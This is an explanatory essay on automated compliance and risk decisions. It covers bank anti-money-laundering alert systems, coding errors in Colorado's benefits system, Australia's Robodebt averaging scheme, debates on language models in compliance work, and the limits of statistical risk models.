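# Reintroducing Human Judgment into Automated Compliance and Risk Decisions

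## Automated compliance and the argument for restoring human judgment

Compliance is the work an organisation does to follow the law and its own rules. Risk management is the work of estimating what might go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and then deciding how much risk to accept. The two overlap a good deal in a bank. A bank that lends to a shaky borrower risks its own money, and financial regulation also requires it to measure that risk and hold capital (its own funds that can absorb losses) against it.

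Automated compliance means using software to determine whether conduct meets a legal or internal rule, and to act or report on the result. Large organisations have too many cases for people to read them all, so software usually reviews them first, and often nobody reviews them afterwards. Beyond banking, welfare agencies use it to determine benefits, websites use it to respond to copyright owners' removal demands, and credit bureaus use it to generate consumer reports. In all these settings, the same code is applied to many people at once, which makes their treatment consistent if the programmer has chosen well but repeats a bad choice across all of them until somebody notices it.

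In "Technologies of Compliance", a 2010 article in the *Texas Law Review*, Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the software that firms use to manage their risks had itself become a source of risk. He saw part of the solution in restoring human judgment, meaning a person's assessment, not fixed in advance by any formula or rule, of a case or system.

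### Rule engines and risk models

A rule engine applies fixed if-then conditions that people wrote. US banks, for instance, must file a currency transaction report when a customer deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day. A rule engine can handle this with a single condition that prepares the report if the day's total exceeds that amount. It needs no other information about the customer, and its output is yes or no.

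A risk model is a statistical or machine-learning method that uses data to estimate the probability or size of a loss or violation. Given a customer's transactions, it might estimate a 3% chance that the customer is laundering money. Somebody still has to choose the probability above which the bank acts, because the estimate alone does not determine what the bank should do.

Rule engines and risk models go wrong in different ways. When a rule engine errs, an engineer can usually find the condition responsible, because a person wrote it. A risk model takes its weights from past cases, so there may be no such condition to find. The fault may lie in the data or in changes in the world since the data were collected.

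Banks use both rule-based monitoring and "intelligent" systems, which adapt to a customer's history or compare the customer with a peer group. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, describes both kinds and gives examples of how monitoring can fail. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US law on reporting suspect money.) The first example concerns structuring, the crime of splitting cash into smaller amounts to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A bank may discover that its structuring filter reacts only to daily cash above $10,000 and so misses the people it was meant to find, who stay just under that amount.

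The other example is a business that cashes cheques for the public, which should be withdrawing currency to pay its customers. If it has always deposited large sums instead, a system that compares new deposits only with the account's history will find nothing odd, even though the pattern makes no sense for that kind of business.

### From transaction to report

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. US banks have to watch for it and send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. For most cases, the only number in the legal test is a $5,000 minimum for the transactions it covers. At or above that amount, a bank must file a report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting law, or that the transaction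 has no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation that the bank can find after examining the facts.

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in fifteen days. No single deposit comes near $10,000, but a filter that adds up cash over a rolling fifteen-day window finds a total of $30,000 and raises an alert, which flags the deposits for review. Nobody at the bank suspects anything yet. The FFIEC says explicitly that the flag does not count as "initial detection" of suspicious activity, because an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house will set off the same kind of filter.

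An analyst then reviews the alert, the account's history and what the owner told the bank about the business, and may also search the news. The analyst closes most alerts at this stage, with a note that the activity makes sense. If it does not, the analyst investigates, writes up the findings and recommends whether to file a report. A designated person or committee makes the final decision. The bank does not have to prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement. It has 30 days to file after a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

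In its manual, the FFIEC calls the decision to file a suspicious activity report "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process. If the bank followed its process and decided not to file, examiners should not criticize the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The FFIEC also asks banks to record their reasons either way, but for decisions not to file, it now refers examiners to guidance the agencies issued in October 2025.

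The law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported them, so the restaurant owner, who knows most about the deposits, gets no chance to dispute the report. The owner can still lose the account, since banks are supposed to have criteria for closing an account after repeated reports.

For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, collected figures from 11 banks and credit unions. One of them, a community bank with $501 million to $600 million in assets, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Sixty became investigations, and nine, or about 0.1%, became reports. GAO put the bank's staff and contractor costs at $4,088 per report filed. That is roughly five dollars per alert, enough to pay for a few minutes of a person's time.

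Larger banks file reports on a somewhat higher share of their alerts. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute report, surveyed 19 banks, each with at least about $50 billion in assets. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, around 4% of the number of alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related duties under the Act, at a cost of about $2.4 billion. The institute lobbies for large banks and wants the rules changed, so it has an interest in figures that make the system look wasteful. GAO's 11 banks are too few to represent the industry. Still, in both samples the vast majority of alerts, between about 96% and 99.9%, led to no report.

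Calling all of those false alarms is imprecise, because an analyst can close an alert on a guilty customer and a report can name an innocent one. The bank seldom finds out whether it was right. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports. That figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 88.6% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators opened that year had at least one filing under the Act associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% of their new investigations began with such a filing. The filings mostly contribute to cases opened for other reasons, and the bank that sent them may never hear that they helped. None of these figures include launderers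 whose deposits set off no filter.

A bank therefore has little evidence for improving its filters or its analysts, and it has good reason to report when in doubt. Federal law shields it from civil liability for the reports it files, while penalties for breaking the Act came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022.

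Human work accounts for most of the cost of the process. The banks GAO reviewed spent about 83% of their suspicious activity reporting costs on monitoring and on investigating alerts, and only about 7% on completing and filing the reports. The time per case varies widely. At one bank, each routine structuring case took less than two hours, while at another, two cases of possible fraud involving older customers took about 80 hours each. Estimates of the average also differ. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that found an average of 21.41 hours of work per report filed, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours.

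With costs like these, banks have begun to automate the analyst's step as well. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a bank in Omaha says AI agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. That figure doesn't show whether the agents' conclusions are right. The accuracy results in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) are less encouraging, with the best of 14 AI models passing 43% of a benchmark's anti-money-laundering investigations.

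### Bamberger's argument

Bamberger wrote in the aftermath of the global financial crisis. Caroline Bradley explains the connection in her November 2009 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work. The Turner Review, a British inquiry into the crisis, noted that regulators had acquiesced while the market relied too heavily on complex mathematical models, especially to work out how much capital banks needed. The G20 leaders and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, still kept firms' own risk management at the centre of their plans for regulation. While much of the public debate was about new institutions and changed rules, Bamberger looked at the private technology that would have to carry those plans out.

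His argument starts with delegation. Regulators had come to rely on financial firms to manage their own risks, and they often preferred broad principles to detailed rules, leaving each firm to work out what the principles required. The firms were too large and the regulation too complex for people to do this case by case, so the firms in turn delegated the work to software.

Before software can apply standards such as "no reasonable explanation" and "reason to suspect", someone has to turn them into conditions a machine can check. In the restaurant example, someone chose $30,000 and fifteen days. In Jotwell, Bradley reports Bamberger's claim that programmers who make such choices are in effect interpreting the law. The law as applied may then differ in important ways from the law that legislators and regulators issued. Regulators deliberately chose a flexible standard, and the code turns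 it into a fixed rule. Under the fifteen-day filter, a customer who deposits $29,000 in the same pattern raises no alert, although the statute sets no threshold at $30,000.

No single person handles the whole translation from law to software. Bamberger describes compliance systems as the product of experts in separate fields who communicate imperfectly with one another. A lawyer may know what the statute requires but have no idea how the filter works, while a programmer may understand the filter but not the statute. The managers who rely on the program may not fully understand how it has altered the law they think they are applying.

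Another part of the argument is that analysts don't see the doubts of the people who built the filter. Those people may have suspected that twenty days would work as well as fifteen, or that the data on past cases were thin. The analyst sees only a flag or a score, which looks firmer than the reasoning behind it. Users then defer to it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Analysts in transaction monitoring dismiss most alerts, but the bank still defers to the system when it trusts the absence of a flag. Unless a teller happens to notice something, a transaction that sets off no filter may pass without anyone having looked at it.

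The last problem is opacity. When a public agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a text that people can read and challenge. A private compliance system has nothing comparable. Bamberger objected to leaving the interpretation of law to "private third-parties invisible to regulators", and he asked how law made in this way measures up to the public-law norms of "accountability, effectiveness and legitimacy". Regulators can't correct interpretations they can't see. Opacity also weakens the original case for delegation, which assumed that firms understand their own risks, because managers may be no better able than regulators to see what the software is doing.

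The point about interpretation fits the bank example very well, since a threshold gives content to a vague legal phrase. The point about opacity now needs qualifying, at least for US banks. FFIEC expects management to document and explain its filtering criteria, control who can change them and have someone independent validate the system. How well these checks work is a separate question, but a bank that follows the FFIEC manual should be able to tell an examiner why its window is fifteen days.

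One objection to this argument is that people interpret the law too. An analyst who finds the restaurant owner's story plausible has also decided, in private, what "reasonable explanation" means, and a colleague at the next desk might have decided differently. Applying any vague standard requires interpretation, so that alone cannot be the complaint against software. Code differs because it fixes the interpretation before any case arises and then applies it to everyone. This is dangerous when the interpretation is poor and hidden, but it helps once somebody finds the error, because one change to the filter corrects the treatment of every later customer. Retraining a few hundred analysts would not achieve that.

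The link to the financial crisis is harder to assess. There is good evidence that banks and their regulators relied too heavily on models, but this does not mean that more human judgment would have prevented the losses. Managers who wanted an optimistic number might have reached one using their own judgment.

### The remedies and what they leave open

According to Bradley's summary in Jotwell, Bamberger drew on this diagnosis to propose more transparency about how compliance systems work, and regulators with enough technical expertise to make use of it. He also wanted regulators and firms to develop risk management systems through a continuing collaboration that would recognise the importance of human judgment.

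Transparency and expertise depend on each other, because disclosure is of little use to an agency whose staff cannot understand it. Transparency can also help launderers avoid detection. Structuring exists because the $10,000 cash threshold is public and people know to keep their transactions below it. According to the Bank Policy Institute, structuring accounted for 18% of alerts at the large banks that sorted their alerts by type. If banks published the rest of their filters, launderers would adjust to those as well. Disclosing the filters only to the regulator avoids this problem, but it gives up the public scrutiny that made ordinary rule-making seem legitimate.

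An agency that helped design a system may be slow to find fault with it afterwards, but the idea of joint development has lasted. Packin (2018), in *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, studied what the industry by then called RegTech, technology that helps firms comply with regulation and monitor their compliance. She warned that it can get in the way of good judgment, because decisions come to depend on code whose reasoning is hard to inspect, often skewed, and based on a changed reading of the law. Like Bamberger, she recommended careful design and a joint effort by regulators and firms. She also cautioned that businesses can use the same technology to evade regulation, and that new demands from regulators have offset many of the savings it was supposed to bring.

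US policy has meanwhile moved towards more automation. In 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, with comments due by 9 June. According to *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the rule would encourage innovative work that demonstrates a programme's effectiveness, including the effective use of artificial intelligence and other advanced monitoring tools. Human judgment could still have a place under the rule, but the incentive would be to adopt the tools.

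Restoring human judgment is the hardest of the remedies to turn into a design. The large banks that the Bank Policy Institute surveyed already had thousands of people working on compliance, and US examiners already treat the decision to report as a matter of judgment. Adding another analyst to the community bank would not obviously help if that analyst also spent a few minutes on each of thousands of alerts, nearly all of which lead to nothing, and never saw the transactions that the filters let through. Removing the filters would be worse, since nobody could read every transaction. The analyst can ask whether a restaurant of that size would take in so much cash, which the filter cannot do, but the filter applies its test more consistently than an analyst can be expected to. A design would have to settle which parts of the work should go to each, and how one can correct the other without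 adding mistakes of its own.

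## What is lost when legal rules become software

### Rules and standards

How far software can take over a legal decision depends partly on whether the law sets a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the outcome for a given set of facts in advance, while a standard supplies a general test that someone has to apply to the facts afterwards. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gives the example of a fifty-mile-an-hour speed limit, which is a rule, and a duty to drive at a speed that is reasonable under the circumstances, which is a standard.

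Rules let people predict the consequences of their conduct, and they make officials treat similar cases alike, whether or not they like the person involved. They also save work, because nobody has to rethink a recurring question. Standards let decision makers fit the outcome to the facts and oblige them to explain their choice. A police officer with a speed gun can easily enforce a 50 mph limit, but it gives them no grounds to stop someone driving at 49 mph past a school in thick fog.

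A programmer cannot fully spell out "reasonable" as a list of conditions, such as one speed for fog and a lower one for fog near a school, because the list has no end (ice, a loose horse, a funeral procession) and each fact can change what the others mean. In the bank example, $30,000 of cash in fifteen days is ordinary for a busy restaurant and odd for one that has closed for repairs, unless the owner has just sold the kitchen equipment. A fixed condition works only if somebody has already thought of the combination of facts and decided what should follow. "Suspicious" is even harder to spell out, because part of the legal test is that the bank can find no reasonable explanation for the transaction, and nobody can list all the reasonable explanations in advance.

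Citron argued that automated systems inherently apply rules, because the software determines the outcome for a set of facts before any case comes up. An agency that automates a standard therefore replaces it with a rule, even if nobody meant to. She advised against automating decisions that call for a standard, and listed signs of them in legal texts, such as a provision that an official "may" do something or that people can plead extenuating circumstances. She also feared that agencies would settle the question based on cost before anyone discussed it. A legal services worker she cites said that technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

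### How programmers change policy

Two years before Bamberger, Citron argued that programmers make law when they encode it, citing a state government's own records. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, she wrote, so a policy's nuances can be lost in code. Few programmers know benefits law, and people who know both fields are scarce and expensive. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to code than questions of degree. US food stamp law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions, which in turn referred to others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also distort the rules if their office has drifted into an unwritten practice that the software then makes permanent.

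Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to determine who qualified for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A contractor built the rule engine, and state programmers filled in the tables of conditions. Citron used a public records request to obtain the notes that the programmers had issued with each correction, and found that they had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. Another denied it to pregnant women. A third cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, which Colorado law did not allow. The system also asked people seeking food stamps whether they were beggars, a question that Citron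 thought arguably created a new rule.

These mistakes produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Some lasted long after they became public. A Denver newspaper reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers got around the system's errors by entering fictitious data. Because the system did not record which rules it had applied in a case, a person who lost benefits could not easily tell whether the cause was a wrong rule or a wrong fact about them.

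With 900 corrections, the problem went well beyond a few slips in difficult passages of the law. Some of the misencoded rules were simple, such as whether a telephone bill counts as a household expense. The figure does not measure how many people each error affected.

A form can also change the law. In 2005 Florida required public assistance applicants to apply online and choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Caseworkers could not override the omission because there was no other way to submit an application. Nobody had formally refused these families, so they had no decision to appeal. The state agreed to fix the form after the families sued.

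### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. A legal blog post, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reprints much of the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

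Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight. People on benefits declared their income to the department as they went along, while employers reported each person's total pay to the tax office for a period of up to a full financial year. The department compared the two sets of figures by computer, and if they differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply, failed to explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

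Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights from July to December, a total of $26,000, then lose the job and claim benefits from January to June. In each of the next thirteen fortnights, the person truthfully declares zero income and receives the full benefit. The employer reports $26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives an income of $1,000 in each, including the thirteen in which the person earned nothing.

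The size of the false debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450, to $50. Although the person owes nothing, the system would calculate an overpayment of $450 for each of the thirteen fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

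Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An article in The Conversation, by an expert who wrote a report for the Commission, explains why steady earnings are a poor assumption for people on benefits. Many don't work standard full-time hours, and students' earnings fit the tax year badly because it doesn't match the academic year.

Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of an overpayment. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Over the life of the scheme, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage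 Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them.

The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. The proposal to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

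Savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Previously, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Now the person had to disprove the debt. The claims went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected to use averaging against most of the people it wrote to. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but the department didn't warn them that the system would then average it.

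IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". That is fair, but it doesn't mean that just any human involvement would have helped. In the manual version the department ran in 2015, staff handled the cases and still raised debts from the tax data when people did not respond. After the online launch, the department still had compliance officers, but they were instructed to direct people to the website. In earlier years, the department had protected people by finding out what they had actually earned before claiming that they owed money. Automation allowed it to skip that work on a scale its staff could never have reached by hand.

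### Mistranslations, bad rules and unforeseen cases

Cancer patients in Colorado lost their insurance because software implemented a clear law incorrectly. Robodebt had similar faults. Its online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. An engineer can fix such errors once somebody has compared the code with the legal text it should implement.

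The averaging was a different kind of fault. The software divided each total by the number of fortnights because the department wanted it to, so a flawless programmer would have produced the same false debts. The code correctly translated a bad rule, though one could also call it a mistranslation of the Social Security Act. The distinction hardly mattered to someone with a false debt, but it affects who can correct the fault. Officials had made the mistake before anyone wrote any code, so checking the software against its specification would not have revealed it. Only someone with authority over the policy could have corrected it.

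A sensible rule, faithfully coded, can still produce the wrong result in a case nobody foresaw. Citron describes Medicaid systems that pay for ten of a particular service when a doctor bills for twelve, because state policy generally covers only ten. Exceptional circumstances could justify all twelve, but no one looks for them unless the doctor asks for a review. Some Robodebt recipients faced a similar difficulty because the employer whose payslips they needed had gone out of business. The Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, said the scheme's business rules had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Programmers can add an exception after each such case comes to light, but the next case will probably be different.

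### The case for code

Officials also misapply the law. Before Colorado launched its system, about 2.93% of its food stamp decisions contained errors. In 2005 its rate was 7.42%, compared with 5.48% nationally. Automation made things worse there, but one botched system is weak evidence about well-built ones. People may also err in a more harmful pattern. Citron concedes that an official with discriminatory motives will consistently hurt one group and favour another, while coding errors are more likely to help some people and hurt others. Colorado's system, for example, gave food stamps to college students who did not qualify.

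She still preferred well-implemented software to discretion where consistency matters more than attention to the individual case, and where human prejudice is a bigger danger than misplaced trust in computers. Currency transaction reports fit that description. Every customer who deals in more than $10,000 of cash in a day should get the same treatment, regardless of an employee's impression of them.

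Another advantage of code is that people can test it before using it to decide real cases. Citron proposed that independent policy experts invent cases, both ordinary and strange, and work out the correct result for each. The agency would run these cases through the system before launch, during implementation and after every policy change. An official's judgment is much harder to test this way, because the official may decide the same case differently next month.

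Such tests would probably have caught many of Colorado's 900 errors. If the testers had worked out the correct answers from the Act, the case of the person with $26,000 from half a year's work would also have exposed the flaw in averaging. But the system would have passed if they had relied on the department's instructions, which is a good reason to use outsiders. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent expert scrutiny. Even a good set of tests will miss cases that nobody thought to include.

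### Language models and compliance work

Citron's claim that software can only apply rules was reasonable in 2008, but language models have weakened it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text in response to a user's input. A bank could give one the restaurant's account history and the owner's explanation, and ask whether the explanation is reasonable, without anyone first having to set limits such as $30,000 or fifteen days.

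Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects such systems to take over most compliance work. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), he predicts that AI will bring the cost of complying so close to zero that we should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. By burden he means paperwork and due diligence, including work that has so far needed interpretation and judgment, but not the cost of changing what a business does. He reasons that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, and that AI is already good at legal work. Language models have passed the bar exam, and in randomised experiments law students who used AI tools worked faster and did better on most tasks. The experiments are weaker evidence for replacement than he suggests, because in each of them a person was using the tool.

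His other evidence includes a German copyright case. LAION, a non-profit organisation, had compiled a list of links to billions of online images, which others used to train AI models. German law let copyright owners opt out of some kinds of data mining if they did so in a "machine readable" form. The owners who sued had objected in ordinary prose in a website's terms of service. A Hamburg court accepted this as machine readable, reasoning that current language models can find and understand such a passage. The ruling is a sign that courts may come to expect firms to use AI to learn their obligations. However, the court was interpreting a statute and did not measure how often models read such terms correctly.

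Ohm says AI cannot do all the work where a regulation requires people to deal with one another, for example through a board review or a public consultation. He also expects it to struggle with regulations that are ambiguous or badly written. The exception for ambiguity may be larger than he allows, because legislators often leave phrases like "reason to suspect" open on purpose, and these are about as hard to apply as carelessly written ones. His essay does not test how accurately models apply such standards. He answers doubts about AI's ability by arguing that if it makes too many errors for simple compliance work, the case for regulating AI becomes stronger. That may be so, but it does not help a bank decide whether to rely on the technology.

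O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, are more cautious than Ohm and expect more costs to remain. They expect AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, to track changes in the law, file reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. But an agent cannot guard a building, stand in for a person where a task requires human input, or shorten a legally required waiting period. Their list of tasks that AI could do includes turning legal requirements into changes to a firm's internal procedures, the step where Citron found policy being distorted.

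Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a regulation until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law restricting the export of AI models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only once an automated system could determine which models it covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a cost of at most $10,000 per evaluation. The system would also have to produce an easy-to-understand summary for a person to review. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the trigger would be hard to design and might delay regulation until after the danger had arrived.

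An error ceiling like this requires an agreed set of right answers to measure the system against, which exists for the $10,000 cash report but mostly doesn't for suspicious activity reports. Two competent analysts can disagree about the same restaurant, and the bank seldom finds out who was right. A regulator could measure how often a model agreed with experienced analysts, which would be useful but would count the analysts' mistakes as correct.

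O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using an approved system properly might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. They would deny this protection to a firm that gave the system incomplete or misleading information, and they want regulators to be confident first that the system achieves the intended results in practice. The condition about information matters because a model that has only the firm's version of events may approve conduct it would have flagged with the full facts.

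By contrast, *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) argues that software should help people apply the law, not replace them. Pasquale accepts a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and he credits tax software with saving Americans countless hours. He objects to moving harder decisions out of human language and into code, which he sees as an attempt to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility that law needs. He also argues that people are entitled to reasons from a responsible person. His extreme example is a traffic camera that takes an unappealable fine straight from a driver's bank account. No official's bias could affect the fine, but whoever programmed the camera would have made the decision without having to answer for it.

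Language models have weakened the part of Pasquale's argument that concerns code, because they can handle an ambiguous phrase without first turning it into a number and can write out reasons. The part about responsibility still holds. A model can write a persuasive explanation of why a bank closed an account, but it cannot be held responsible for the decision, and someone at the bank has to be. Pasquale also observes that the worse people currently do a job, the better a machine looks in comparison. A bank that can pay for only a few minutes of an analyst's attention per alert may already be giving its customers little considered human judgment.

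### Which faults language models remove

Language models could help most with finding mistranslations. A model could compare each of Colorado's coded conditions with the federal and state regulations and list apparent conflicts. It could also draft many of the test cases that Citron wanted experts to write. Its mistakes would do limited harm because a programmer would check each suggestion before changing the code. Letting the model decide claims directly from the text of the law would avoid the translation into code, but it is riskier because the model may misread the law. Current models are still unreliable at comparable work, such as anti-money-laundering investigations.

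Models do little about bad rules. If the department had set a model to average people's income, the model would have done so. It might have flagged the conflict with the Act, but staff at Social Services did that in 2014 and the scheme went ahead. When the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, began to investigate in 2017, one of Social Services' in-house lawyers wrote an advice that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no legislation or case law. Ministers and officials who wanted the savings already had legal analysis, and making it cheaper would not obviously have changed their minds.

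Unforeseen cases are harder to assess. A grandmother in Florida applying for her grandchild could have explained her situation to a language model in her own words, so the missing menu option would not have stopped her. A model given a doctor's notes could also identify an unusual reason for two extra treatments, but it would need permission to depart from the usual limit. Robodebt's central problem was that the department had stopped collecting the facts that would have shown who owed money, and a model could not have worked out those facts from the annual total alone.

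But this flexibility gives up some of the consistency that made code attractive. If a model weighs each explanation on its merits, two claimants in the same position may get different answers because one writes better. Mistakes are also harder to correct. Once Colorado's programmers got around to the cancer rule, they could correct it for every patient with one change to a table. When a model rejects a claim for a bad reason, there is no table entry to change, and a new instruction that fixes one claim may alter the outcome of others.

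## What risk scores and models leave out

A risk model can fail even when everyone involved understands the law, because the past cases it is built on can be misleading in ways that are not visible in the final score.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Under risk, people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. They can calculate this in advance, as with dice, or find it by counting, as when a champagne maker records how many bottles burst. Under uncertainty, they have no such group to count and may not even know which outcomes are possible.

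Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, argue that financial crises involve uncertainty rather than measurable risk. Crises are rare and their causes are poorly understood. Small differences can also have large effects. If two banks look identical, one may fail harmlessly while the other brings down its creditors, depending on who those creditors are. Prices also depend on what people believe about the future, which can change overnight.

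A bank with thousands of past structuring cases can estimate a customer's probability of structuring more or less by counting. It has no comparable record for a payment method that launched last month. The software can print "3%" in both situations, and an analyst can't tell from the figure whether it is based on a long record.

### Reference classes

A reference class is the group of past cases that supplies the probability for a new one. Every case belongs to many such groups. Suppose the bank reviewing the restaurant owner with the run of $3,000 cash deposits has investigated 2,000 restaurants and reported 20 of them (1%). It has also investigated 100 customers of all kinds who made similar runs of deposits, and reported 30 (30%). Only four customers were restaurants with that pattern, and the bank reported one (25%). The owner's probability of deserving a report is 1%, 30% or 25%, depending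 on which group the bank uses, and all three figures are calculated correctly.

The last group resembles the owner most closely, but one new case would move its figure to 20% or 40%. A statistical model can combine the groups, and tests on new cases will show which combination predicts best on average. Someone still has to decide which facts about customers to record, and that decision limits which groups the model can form.

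Bank regulators have grouped borrowers in different ways. As Aikman and colleagues describe, the first Basel accord of 1988 put all corporate loans in one class and required £8 of capital for every £100 lent. The 2004 revision let banks sort borrowers into grades and estimate the average probability of default in each. These classes are narrower, but a bank still assigns each firm the average for its grade, even if the firm differs from others in that grade.

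### Change after training

A model's training data come from before it was built. If borrowers, prices or criminals later behave differently (distribution change), the model keeps producing probabilities based on the old patterns until someone retrains it.

Aikman and colleagues showed how relying on a short run of data can hurt a bank. They simulated a large loan book using records of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011, a period in which long quiet stretches alternated with bursts of defaults. The simulated bank set its capital using the 2004 formula and each grade's average default rate over the previous five years, the shortest window the rules allowed. After a few quiet years, the estimated default probabilities fell and so did the required capital, which left the bank with too little when defaults rose again. Losses exceeded capital in about 1% of years, ten times the rate the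 formula's designers intended.

Under the simpler fixed requirements, losses never exceeded capital, but the bank had to hold about 50% more capital than under the formula. For a fairer comparison, the researchers scaled one set of fixed requirements to match the formula's average capital, and the fixed requirements still did better.

A window of roughly 20 years brought the model's failure rate down to the intended level. However, an average over a long window adjusts slowly to a lasting change, because most of the data still comes from before the change. During a calm period, nobody can be sure whether the calm is temporary or permanent.

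### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Predictions about refused applicants from a model trained on the lender's records are therefore guesses based on people who differed enough to be approved.

Banks have the same problem with money laundering. Suppose 100 customers launder money, 40 by splitting up cash and 60 by paying false invoices, and the bank's filter catches only split cash. If the bank investigates only those 40, the other 60 enter its records as ordinary customers. A model trained on those records will give false invoices little or no weight, and more data of the same kind will only make that mistaken estimate more precise.

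A government rescue can also hide a bank's failure. Very few large banks technically defaulted in the global financial crisis, because governments stepped in. To study which banks had failed, Aikman and colleagues had to decide what counted as failure. They mostly followed an existing test that required at least three of six signs, such as partial nationalisation or extensive emergency lending. According to *Forecasting Bank Leverage*, nobody can estimate the standard early-warning models while few or no banks are failing, so the models are not updated in good times.

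### Measurable targets

A model has to predict something recorded in the data, and this may differ from what the organisation cares about. A bank wants to find money launderers, but its files show whether analysts reported a customer. A model trained to predict these reports will reproduce the analysts' habits, including their tendency to report when in doubt.

A measure that substitutes for the real goal tends to lose its value when it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a bank rewards its staff for raising the share of alerts that end in a report, they can do so by switching off the filters for difficult cases, and the bank then finds fewer money launderers. Banks that calculate their own capital requirements have a similar incentive to choose model settings that let them hold less capital.

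### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl is best known for showing how well simple formulas do against experts, but in the 1950s he also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula uses years of data on a man's Friday evenings to predict that he has a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who knows about the injury should disregard the prediction, however accurate the formula has been.

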